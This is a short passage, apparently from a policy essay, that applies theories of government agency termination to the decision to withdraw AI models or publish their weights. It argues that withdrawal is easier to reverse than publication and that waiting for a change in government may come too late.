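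Carpenter and Lewis assume that governments hesitate to close an agency because they cannot easily undo the decision. Withdrawing an AI model is easier to undo, because a developer that keeps the weights can restore the model within days. Once the developer has published the weights, however, it can never recall every copy. When the evidence is unclear, wrongly withdrawing a model is therefore usually easier to correct than wrongly publishing its weights.

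Waiting for a better political moment may also be a mistake. Bardach thought most terminations came after a change of power, and opponents of an ordinary agency can usually wait for one because the agency will still be there to close. If Barnett is right, by the time a government determined to restrain AI takes office, cheap training and copied models may already have put AI beyond its control.
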